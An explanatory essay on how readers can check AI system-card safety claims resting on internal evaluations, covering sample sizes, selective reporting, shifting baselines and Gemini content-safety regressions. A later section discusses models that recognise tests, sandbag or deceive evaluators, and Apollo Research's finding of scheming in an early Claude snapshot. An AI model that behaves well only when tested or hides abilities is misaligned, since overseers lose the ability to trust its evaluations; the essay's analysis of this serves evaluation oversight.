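# Verifying system-card safety claims that rest on unpublished internal evaluations

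## System cards and the internal tests behind them

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it for safety, and which safeguards come with it. Some companies call this document a model card or a model report. "Model card" is the older term, from a 2019 proposal for documenting machine-learning models. Strictly, a model card covers only the model, while a system card also covers the filters, tools and settings around it. But developers do not keep to this distinction, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

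The 2019 template suits safety results poorly. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, points out that the template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated section for safety tests or risk assessments. Developers have each filled the gap in their own way. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names across the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from the sharing site Hugging Face.

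System cards have also grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its February model, Claude Opus 4.6, runs past 200 pages. It covers topics including coding benchmarks, refusals of harmful requests, honesty, sabotage and the model's ability to help with biological weapons. Anthropic ran the evaluations itself, except where it names an outside tester. Some were public tests written by others. Others were internal evaluations in the full sense, meaning tests that the developer builds, runs and scores itself.

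The results inform decisions before anyone outside the company sees the card. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic measured dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, a separate internal team criticised it, and the company consulted outside experts on the final results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post under Anthropic's own safety policy, then decided which level of safeguards the model needed. After release, the card reaches policymakers, auditors and customers, who took no part in the testing but make their own decisions about the model. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a card with each model and a risk report on the dangers its models pose every three to six months.

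### What it takes to check one sentence

System cards sometimes include statements close to "performance on our internal evaluation improved". In the summary of its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model "improved in biological weapons conversations and regressed in tracking and surveillance" in multi-turn tests.

Anthropic explains in its guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its abilities. Such an evaluation checks whether the model did the right thing given a certain input. To check the claim, a reader therefore has to reconstruct a score, which requires six things.

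The evidence a test provides depends on its questions. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four options: London, Paris, Rome or Vientiane. Both versions test geography, but they provide different kinds of evidence. Batalis's biology example is closer to what system cards report. Finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. The mix of questions also matters. If every question is a harmful request, a model that refuses everything gets full marks, so a reader would want to know whether the test also included harmless requests that the model should answer.

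The scoring rule can change what a number means. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for "evaluation awareness" (recognising that it is being tested) in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. On the judge's ten-point scale, a 6 requires that the awareness connect to a concrete choice or action, so the 43% is not the share of transcripts in which the model noticed the test. Transcripts in which it noticed the test but did nothing about it score between 2 and 5, as do those where the evidence is merely weak. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) had the rubric and still found the prevalence unclear.

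Test results also depend on the exact model version and its settings. Developers save "snapshots" of a model during training and test several of them. For Opus 4.6, these included "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. This is cautious when judging whether a model might be dangerous, but it would be misleading to compare one model's best score from many snapshots with another model's single score. Settings can matter as much as the version. On one automated test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) as with Anthropic's standard one.

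"Improved" also needs a baseline, the earlier result that the developer compares with the new one. The Opus 5.5 summary compares the model with Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests, but with Claude Mythos 5.1 on biology and AI research. Each choice may be reasonable, but a reader has to notice that the baseline changes. The developer must also have run the same test on both models. Anthropic wrote harder safeguard tests for Opus 4.6 because models were close to the maximum score on the old ones, so results from the old tests can't serve as a baseline for results from the new ones.

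The fifth item is the amount of testing, meaning the number of questions and the number of runs of each. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect with other questions of the same kind, is 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. With 1,000 questions, the interval around 83% would shrink to roughly 81% to 85%. Repeating the same 100 questions ten times is no substitute for adding questions, because it averages out the model's randomness but not the luck of which questions the developer picked.

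Repeating an evaluation does expose other problems. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, traces large variation between runs to ambiguous tasks, graders that score identical answers differently, and files left over from an earlier trial that reveal the solution to the model.

The last item is a list of the other tests that the developer ran. An improvement on one test is weaker evidence if the developer ran twenty and the other nineteen showed none, and a developer that chooses what to publish after seeing the results can leave those nineteen out. A card's wording sometimes limits a claim to the published tests. For example, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 matches or beats two earlier models on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card", which leaves open how many it did not report. The same summary does include several regressions, so Anthropic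 was not publishing only good news. A full list would also help address a worry from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous reader of the Claude 4 card, that the card might have looked no different if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. That depends on whether any test on the list could have caught such a model.

### Degrees of secrecy

Outsiders know more about some unpublished tests than others, but fully public tests are the most open. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) runs 24 models on five safety benchmarks, and anyone with access to the same models can repeat the exercise. *HELM Safety* also cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, of which developers and evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024.

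Other tests have a public description but hidden questions. The Opus 5.5 summary, for example, describes an "agentic influence campaign evaluation" that scores how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. Readers can use this description to judge whether the test is relevant to the claim, but not whether the score is right. Someone other than the developer can score a test with hidden questions. The ARC Foundation, for instance, reports scores on the "semi-private" question set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles.

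When a developer gives only the name of an internal test, a reader learns only that the test exists and what general field it covers. For example, the table of contents of the Opus 4.6 card lists six tasks under "Internal AI research evaluation suite 1", including time series forecasting and LLM training, but nothing under "Internal AI research evaluation suite 2".

The least transparent claims give a verdict without a score. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 summary that "our internal measures do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its pace of development. The sentence gives a threshold and a conclusion but not the measures or their values, so a reader who stops there has to take Anthropic's word for it. The figures behind a summary's verdict may appear a hundred pages later, though, so it is worth checking the rest of the card before concluding that they are missing.

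One card can mix all of these. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes results "across our internal evaluation suite" and, one sentence away, names tests such as ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz.

### Why developers withhold tests

The best-supported reason for keeping test questions private is contamination. Once questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. This happened with ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first reported training only on the test's public training questions. Anthropic later corrected the card to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that also included the public test questions. It replaced the public-set scores with scores on the ARC Foundation's semi-private set, which was possible only because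 those questions had been withheld.

Answers can also leak during a test. BrowseComp is a public benchmark on which models search the web for hard-to-find facts. In a later version of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic disclosed 11 cases of unintended solutions in one configuration. With the leaks blocked, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Outsiders can weigh this small correction because Anthropic published the count.

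A second reason for withholding a test's contents is that publishing them could be dangerous. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may need questions and model answers about building weapons, and a complete record of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) would be a manual for attackers. ISED accepts both reasons, but asks evaluators to instead publish how they built and validated the dataset, a general description of it, and possibly some invented sample questions. It also suggests that governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public does.

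Developers also cite commercial secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that some information relevant to the company's safety work is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic says it redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of safety goals, to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version. Of the three reasons, commercial secrecy is the hardest for an outsider to assess, because only the company knows what a competitor could do with the information.

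Each reason justifies withholding some of the six items and not others:

| Item | Contamination | Danger | Commercial secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Yes | Yes, in fields such as biology and cybersecurity | Sometimes, if they come from the company's own work |
| Scoring rule | Only the parts that give away answers | Only the parts that give away answers | Rarely |
| Model version and settings | No | Attack prompts and details of safeguards | Private scaffolds and training details |
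| Baseline | No | No | Only if it is an unreleased model |
| Number of questions and runs | No | No | No |
| Other tests run | No | Their contents, but not how many there were | Perhaps their subjects, but not how many there were |

Publishing a test's sample size, its confidence intervals and the name of the released model used as a baseline would not reveal test questions or teach anyone to make a pathogen, and would be of little use to a competitor. The usual reasons for withholding information therefore don't explain why a system card omits these details.

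Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* lists what the company considers rigorous enough to build on when other people do the testing. It accompanies a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects its users. Anthropic wants each evaluation to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. Researchers should check automated graders against human experts and report how often the two agree, and a model should not grade itself or related models. They should also run each evaluation several times and average the scores. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for simple one-question tests. It also asks for enough code, data or other detail for a third party to reproduce the results.

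The request for open data cannot fully apply to a test about weapons, because developers have good reason not to release that data. A system card could still report the pass mark, the grader's agreement with human experts, and the number of items and runs without revealing any questions.

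## How much an unchecked claim of improvement is worth

A reader who can't reconstruct a score can still work out how far a claim should move their opinion. This takes two probabilities: the chance that the developer would publish the claim if the new model really is safer, and the chance that it would publish the same claim if the model is no safer than before. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

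odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is safer, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that a safer model always yields a gain the developer can report, and that an unchanged model yields a false gain 5% of the time. If the developer picked one test in advance, a reported gain has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. It should raise the reader's odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%. A reader who started at 20% would end up at 83%.

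Every real test misses some improvements, but this weakens a claim of improvement less than false gains do. If a safer model showed a gain only 80% of the time, the ratio would still be 16 and the first reader would still reach 94%.

### Picking the best result

If the developer runs ten independent tests and publishes whichever one shows a gain, an unchanged model has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of showing at least one false gain. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.5, so a reader who started out 50% confident that the model had improved should end up about 71% confident.

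| Tests to choose from | Chance of at least one false gain | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 95% | 83% |
| 3 | 14% | 7.0 | 88% | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 61% | 28% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 | 52% | 21% |

Real tests overlap, which weakens this effect. Scores on two tests of harmful requests tend to rise and fall together, and ten copies of the same test would be no worse than one. Ten related tests therefore give a ratio between 2.5 and 20.

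Seeing the other nine results can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, more realistically, that a safer model shows a gain on any given test half the time. The chance of exactly one gain in ten is then about 1% for a safer model and 32% for an unchanged one. Someone who saw the whole list would drop from 50% to about 3%, while someone who heard only about the gain would rise to 71%. (The model might really be safer in that one area, but then the developer should claim only that.)

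Developers can choose how to run a test as well as which tests to run. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI prompted the model to reason step by step on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and compared its score of 88.7% with rivals' scores obtained without such prompting. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

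When a developer claims to rule out a risk, the convenient result is "no effect", so the usual precautions against false positives can work in the developer's favour. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and divided the task into five stages. Testing several hypotheses at once raises the chance of a false positive, so OpenAI set a stricter threshold, as if the stages were five separate tests, and reported no statistically significant effect. This correction also makes a real effect easier to miss. Chan objects that the stages were parts of one task. Adding the scores together gave a statistically significant improvement for experts.

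### Small samples

The 5% false-gain rate is based on the assumption that the developer has excluded most of the lucky results. Readers can't tell whether the developer has done this when a system card omits the number of prompts.

Take a test with 200 prompts. The old model breaks the rules on 12 of them (6%) and the new model on 8 (4%). The developer can truthfully write "a third fewer violations". But the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary from one set of prompts to another, is

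√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The gap itself is only 2 points. If both models really had a violation rate of 5%, a drop at least this large would still turn up about one time in five. If the rate really had fallen from 6% to 4%, it would turn up about 55% of the time. The likelihood ratio for "we saw a drop of at least two points" is therefore about 2.6, so this single test, chosen honestly in advance, is worth about as much as the best of ten good ones.

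Detecting such a drop 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, takes roughly 1,900 prompts per model. That is nearly twice the 1,000 items that Anthropic suggests to outside researchers as a rough guide for simple tests. The number is high because violations are rare. A fall from 60% to 40% is also "a third fewer", but it would be easy to detect on 200 prompts, where it would be about four standard errors.

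A developer can learn more by giving both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the new model fixed four of the old model's twelve failures and added none. If fixes and new failures were equally likely, all four changes would be fixes only one time in sixteen. But if the new model fixed ten failures and added six, the totals would still be 12 and 8, and chance could easily produce that split. Readers can't distinguish these cases if the card gives only the two percentages.

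### A baseline that moves

Suppose three successive models have violation rates of 8%, 12% and 11%, measured on enough prompts that noise is negligible. The developer can correctly report in the third model's card that it improved on the second, even though it breaks the rules over a third more often than the first. Readers can discover this only if the developer disclosed the regression in the second model's card and kept using the same test. The risk of misleading readers is greatest when a developer publishes only the change from an earlier model, as Google and OpenAI have both done.

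Slow drift is harder to notice. If the rate rises from 8% to 9%, then 10%, then 11%, with 200 prompts each time, each step is well within one standard error. Three cards in a row can then report no significant change, even though the rate ends up at the same 11%. Publishing the rates would reveal both patterns, as would keeping one old model as a permanent reference.

Comparing a new model with an outdated rival can also make the new model look better. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March 2023. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan found scores for both. Chan didn't think the choice unreasonable, since the GPT-4 scores came from OpenAI's own announcement, and still judged Claude 3 slightly better in use.

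### Tuning against a secret test

Keeping a test secret stops its questions from leaking into other companies' training data, but the developer's own staff can still overfit the test. Because they see the score every time they run it, they can find ways to raise the score without improving the behaviour the test is supposed to measure, even if they never train on its questions.

A developer can report an improvement that isn't real by testing several versions of a model and choosing the one that scores best. Suppose it tests 20 snapshots on 200 prompts, and every snapshot has a true violation rate of 6%. The scores will scatter around 6% by chance, and the lowest will typically be about 3%. If the developer releases that snapshot, it can report that violations have halved, but on 200 new prompts of the same kind, the rate would go back to about 6%.

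The other way is to train on the failures. Engineers read the 12 prompts the model failed on, write training examples that resemble them, and run the test again. The score improves whether the model has learned a general rule or has only learned to behave well in cases that look like those 12.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines both effects on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete there. The study found that some companies had tested many private variants and published a score for only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper's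 conference version reports that one provider tested 27 private variants before publishing a model that ranked second.

Every score combines a model's real strength with some luck, so the highest of several scores is on average too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

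How much a company gains this way is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. They did, but a company exploits exactly this kind of noise when it picks the highest score. The intervals extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, which is much closer to LMArena's figure than to 100.

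A better argument from LMArena is that users keep voting after a model's release, so any part of its score that was due to luck fades. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants in private, but a released model's score is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Internal evaluations have no equivalent, so if a developer publishes the score that guided its choice of snapshot, no new prompts from outside will correct it.

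In the same study, Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training towards a test. They trained models with a fixed budget and varied the share of training data that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts similar to those on the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 items and an AI judge, so the result proves nothing about the live leaderboard. This is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but an internal safety evaluation with fixed prompts and an automated grader looks much more like ArenaHard than like the live leaderboard.

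### What a missing result means

Readers might try to protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything a developer leaves out. Milgrom (1981) gives a well-known economic argument for doing so in *Good News and Bad News*. If a salesman may withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them, the buyer should take whatever is missing to be unfavourable. Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

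Suppose five developers have models with violation rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If none of them publishes its rate, readers can only assume the average, 6%. The developers at 2% and 4% lose by this, so they publish. The average of the remaining three is 8%, so now the developer at 6% gains by publishing. That leaves two with an average of 9%, so the one at 8% publishes too. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, so readers can infer its rate from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

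Milgrom points out that the argument relies on the strong assumption that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". The paper mentions that the buyer may not know how many facts the salesman has, but doesn't explore this possibility.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that competitors couldn't use. One answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information to disclose. Suppose each of the five developers has only a 50% chance of having run the test. Some silent developers then have no result to publish, so readers can't assume the worst. By the same reasoning as before, the developers at 2%, 4% and 6% publish if they have a result, while those at 8% and 10% keep quiet. Readers should then infer a rate of about 6.9% from silence, which is only slightly worse than the overall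 average of 6% and far below the actual rate of the developer at 10%.

*The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a later paper on company earnings forecasts, lists this uncertainty among the frictions that prevent unravelling, along with the cost of revealing proprietary information. Both apply to system cards, though not to every omission. If a developer reports a test in three cards and drops it from the fourth without explanation, readers have good reason to suspect a bad result. Readers who have never heard of a test can infer almost nothing from its absence. Omitting a sample size is more suspicious than withholding the test questions, because none of the usual reasons for secrecy applies to a sample size.

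A 200-page card can look like full disclosure and still be selective. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested how people handle such selection in an experiment with 414 students. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew some lettered balls from it. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. The sender could show a limited number of the drawn balls to a receiver, who then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more for a high estimate, and receivers earned more for an accurate one.

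When the sender could show one ball, theory predicted that the correlation between the urn's true colour and the receiver's estimate would be 0.48 if the sender had drawn one ball, 0.45 if ten, and 0.05 if fifty. Choosing among ten balls lowers the correlation only slightly, because a sender who has ten balls and still can't show an A probably has the yellow urn. With fifty, almost every sender has an A to show, so seeing one is almost no evidence of the urn's colour. Similarly, a weak result is damning if it is the best of many. Receivers can reason like this only if they know how many balls the sender drew. The experimenters told them, but a system card may not list all the tests the developer ran.

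Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from, but their estimates were still too high in every version of the experiment. Senders with a choice of balls nearly always showed as many as they were allowed, so a rule requiring them to fill every slot would have changed little. Farina and colleagues also found that a minority of senders behaved better than the theory predicts and refused to show flattering balls from a yellow urn. In an earlier experiment on senders who simply stay silent, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) likewise found that many receivers were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. People who read system cards seldom get feedback on whether a safety claim was true.

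Developers also decide what kind of result a test produces. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) predict in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers choose what information to provide, pass/fail tests will tend to dominate the market. Claims that give a verdict without a score fit that prediction.

Forcing developers to reveal every result could backfire, however. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company and a regulator whose safety standard is stricter than the company's. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop testing while the results still look good, because one more test might produce weak evidence of danger that is enough for the regulator to withdraw the product but not enough to convince the company. In private, the company would keep testing and would report any danger that was serious by its own standard.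 Hidden testing can therefore leave both better off when their standards differ greatly, but the regulator does better with open testing when they mostly agree. Having the company commit in advance to how long it will test doesn't solve the problem in this model, since the company can commit to less testing.

### Whether a misaligned model could have produced the same card

In the examples so far, the developer does the selecting. Responding to the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, nostalgebraist raised the further possibility that the model itself was behaving well only because it was being tested. If the model were deceptive, nostalgebraist asked, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" Anthropic had tested many snapshots of Opus 4 during training. As nostalgebraist reads the card, the company used the results to guide further training and released a version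 once it passed enough tests. A bad model could survive this process if it recognised tests and behaved well in order to get released, or if it had learned to behave well only in the situations that Anthropic tests.

This suggests a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the card should hardly change a reader's beliefs. Whether this is right depends on which kind of bad model we consider.

The calculation for the model that behaves well only in tested situations is the same as for picking the best of several tests. Suppose a misaligned snapshot has a 5% chance of passing all the tests by luck. If the developer tries 20 independent snapshots, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. nostalgebraist calls a snapshot that passes this way a "lucky roll" and proposes holding some tests back and running them only on the final version. If those tests were just as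 hard to pass by luck, the ratio would return to 20. But this works only once, because if the model fails, the developer will presumably fix it and test again, which makes the held-back tests part of the tuning.

A co-author of the card replied to nostalgebraist that this described the process poorly. The co-author said the team had mostly searched for inputs that made the model misbehave, adapting the search as it went, and had not tried very hard to make the model pass. The co-author conceded that repeating such a search until it found nothing would raise many of the same problems. If this account is right, Anthropic made few attempts that could have produced a lucky pass, and the ratio for Opus 4 was well above 1.6.

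The deceptive model is harder to rule out by testing. In a passage of the card quoted by Gruber (2025), Anthropic reports that no snapshot showed significant signs of systematic deception or of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability). If a deceptive model had an even chance of being detected in each snapshot, it would go undetected in all five only 3% of the time, and five clean results would give a likelihood ratio of about 32 in favour of the model not being deceptive. But this assumes the results are independent. A model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the next, so five clean results may provide little more evidence than one.

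Suppose one in five misaligned models is skilled enough at deception to pass every test of this type. Then even if the tests catch all the others, an aligned model is at most five times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, and a reader who starts out 50% confident that the model is aligned can't get past 83%. More tests of the same type won't raise that limit. Raising it would take tests that the model can't tell from real use, or evidence that the model isn't capable of such deception.

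The co-author relied on the second kind of evidence, and doubted that Opus 4 could fake good behaviour in training without being given information about its situation and without leaving traces in its written reasoning. If so, the share of skilled deceivers might be one in a hundred, which would limit the ratio to 100. But the argument holds only while models lack this ability, and the co-author offered it for the near term. They also wished the team had more thoroughly investigated the model's ability to sandbag. nostalgebraist also strongly doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive, but mostly for reasons outside the card, such as having used the model and trusting that Anthropic had seen more evidence than it published.

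The co-author's main reply was that the alignment assessment was never a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe to release. The case for releasing Opus 4 rested mainly on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, which a different part of the card covers. That answers anyone who took the assessment as proof of safety. But the assessment was still relevant to the release, since Anthropic wrote in the card's abstract that the testing it describes informed the decision.

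Anthropic also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found so much scheming and deception in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Apollo did not test the final model. A developer filtering out unwelcome results would probably have omitted this one, so its publication is good evidence that Anthropic was candid. It is much weaker evidence about the released model, because a deceptive model could mislead a candid developer too.

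## Google reports safety as a change from an earlier model

Google also publishes unwelcome test results, but in a form that is hard to interpret. In the model cards for Gemini, its main family of AI models, Google reports each new model's results on several automated content-safety tests only as changes from an earlier Gemini model, without either model's scores. It used nearly the same table from spring 2025 to summer 2026, so readers can follow a single test through several cards and try to work out whether Gemini became safer.

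### The Gemini 2.5 Flash regression

In spring 2025, news sites reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, did worse on safety tests than Gemini 2.0 Flash. All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns*, for example, gave declines of 4.1% in "text-to-text safety" and 9.6% in "image-to-text safety". These tests measure how often the model breaks Google's content rules when responding to text and image prompts, respectively. The rules forbid hate speech, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, among other things.

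Both figures are correct, but they describe a preview version from April. The June update of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) also has results for the final version, which did worse on all three safety tests:

| Automated test | Preview against 2.0 Flash | Final version against 2.0 Flash | An increase means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +4.1 | +8.7 | More violations |
| Multilingual safety | −0.49 | +1.55 | More violations |
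| Image safety | +9.6 | +12.9 | More violations |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 | Better tone |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 | Better performance |

The text regression more than doubled between the preview and the final version, so anyone who remembers only the 4.1% underestimates it. (The preview figures match the ones in the news reports. Google may have copied them into the June card without running the tests again, in which case the two columns might come from slightly different versions of the tests.)

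Google DeepMind calls each figure an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which most naturally means percentage points. If 2.0 Flash broke the rules on 10% of the text prompts, for example, an increase of 8.7 percentage points would mean that the final version of 2.5 Flash broke them on 18.7%. A relative increase of 8.7% would mean about 10.9%. In July 2026, Google DeepMind made this clearer by putting "percentage point" in the column heading of *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026).

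Readers can't recover the starting rate from the change. If 2.0 Flash had a violation rate of 2% on text prompts, the rate rose more than fivefold, to 10.7%. If it started at 30%, it rose by less than a third, to 38.7%. Since the starting rate can't be negative, the final version must have broken the rules on at least 8.7% of the text prompts and 12.9% of the image prompts. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, since a safety test may consist mostly of prompts that invite violations.

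A rate from the older model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash*, couldn't supply the missing figure either. Google warns in the 2.5 Flash card that it has since improved the tests and that the new results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

### Google's explanation

Google says it trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions more closely and to answer prompts that earlier models may have refused by mistake. The 33.5-point gain in following instructions is consistent with that. A model that answers more borderline prompts has more opportunities to break a rule, and some loss of safety might be acceptable if the model is more useful. But it's hard to judge whether this loss is acceptable without knowing how often either model broke the rules or refused harmless requests.

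Google DeepMind also had people review the answers that the automated grader had flagged. They found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or "not egregious". The non-egregious violations mostly came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction. The false positives broke no rule, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so we can't subtract them from the 8.7 points.

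False positives also explain less than it might seem. Suppose the grader catches every real violation but wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable answers, and that *f* is the same for both models. Then

measured change = real change × (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 5%, a real increase of 9 points would show up as about 8.6. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on both models, they make a regression look slightly smaller but can't create one. False positives could produce the regression only if the grader made more of them on the new model. This is plausible here because a grader is more likely to misread a scene with a bigoted character than a refusal. Google could settle the question by reviewing 2.0 Flash's flagged answers in the same way and publishing both error rates.

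Google has better evidence but reports it in less detail. Besides its development tests, staff outside the model's development team run what Google calls assurance evaluations. The developers get only high-level findings and never see the prompts, which protects against tuning that can raise a score without improving behaviour. Google DeepMind reports that the model's performance on the content rules in these evaluations, including child safety, was "similar" to that of 2.0 Flash.

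The development tests showed a regression of roughly 9 to 13 points on text and images, while the better-protected assurance tests showed little or no change. The assurance prompts may concentrate on more serious harms, or there may be too few of them to detect a change of this size. Google gives no scores for these tests, so readers can't tell whether either explanation is right.

Outside observers were more worried. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), from the OECD's incident monitor, classed the regression as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but hadn't yet done so. The title suggests that part of the concern was that Google was about to offer Gemini to children. Whether a violation is "not egregious" depends on the audience, and sexually suggestive fiction that is a minor violation for an adult user may be more serious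 for a child.

### Following one test through later cards

Google compares each new Flash model with the one before it. After the regression in 2.5 Flash, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* both reported fewer text violations, as did the card for 3.6 Flash.

| Model | Compared with | Change in text violations, in points | What changed in the reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
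| 2.5 Flash, final version (June 2025) | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | **Break:** Google had updated the tests since earlier cards |
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | **Break:** Google had updated the tests again by November; a refusal test replaces the instruction test |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | Blue and orange replace green and red as the colours for better and worse |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | **Break:** updated tests; units and the better direction now marked |

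These changes can't be added up reliably, because Google changed the tests along the way. The total would be +0.35 points, which would put Gemini 3.6 Flash about where 2.0 Flash had been, despite three reported improvements in a row. It is also unclear which version of 2.5 Flash served as the baseline for 3 Flash, and if it was the April preview, the total becomes −4.25. The cards show that Google reported progress three times, but not whether the Flash model of July 2026 broke the rules less often than 2.0 Flash did.

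The next card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, describes the model as performing "similarly" to 3.6 Flash on safety and tone, which is useful only to someone who already knows how safe 3.6 Flash was. It is followed by Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for a model based on 3.7 Flash.

In the separate series for Google's larger Pro models, the summaries are sometimes more favourable than the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that "overall" the new model "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone". Text violations fell by 10.4 points, but image violations rose by 3.1 points and multilingual violations by 0.2. The word "overall" is defensible because the text improvement is larger than the two regressions combined, but the summary would mislead someone who mainly wants the model to handle images.

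Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses almost the same sentence, although text violations had risen by 0.10 points and multilingual violations had also risen slightly. Only the image test could support a claim of better safety. A change of 0.10 points is one prompt in a thousand, so it is probably noise, and "similar", the word Google later used for 3.7 Flash, would have described the text result better. Google writes that it expects variation in these tests but doesn't say how much, or how many prompts they contain.

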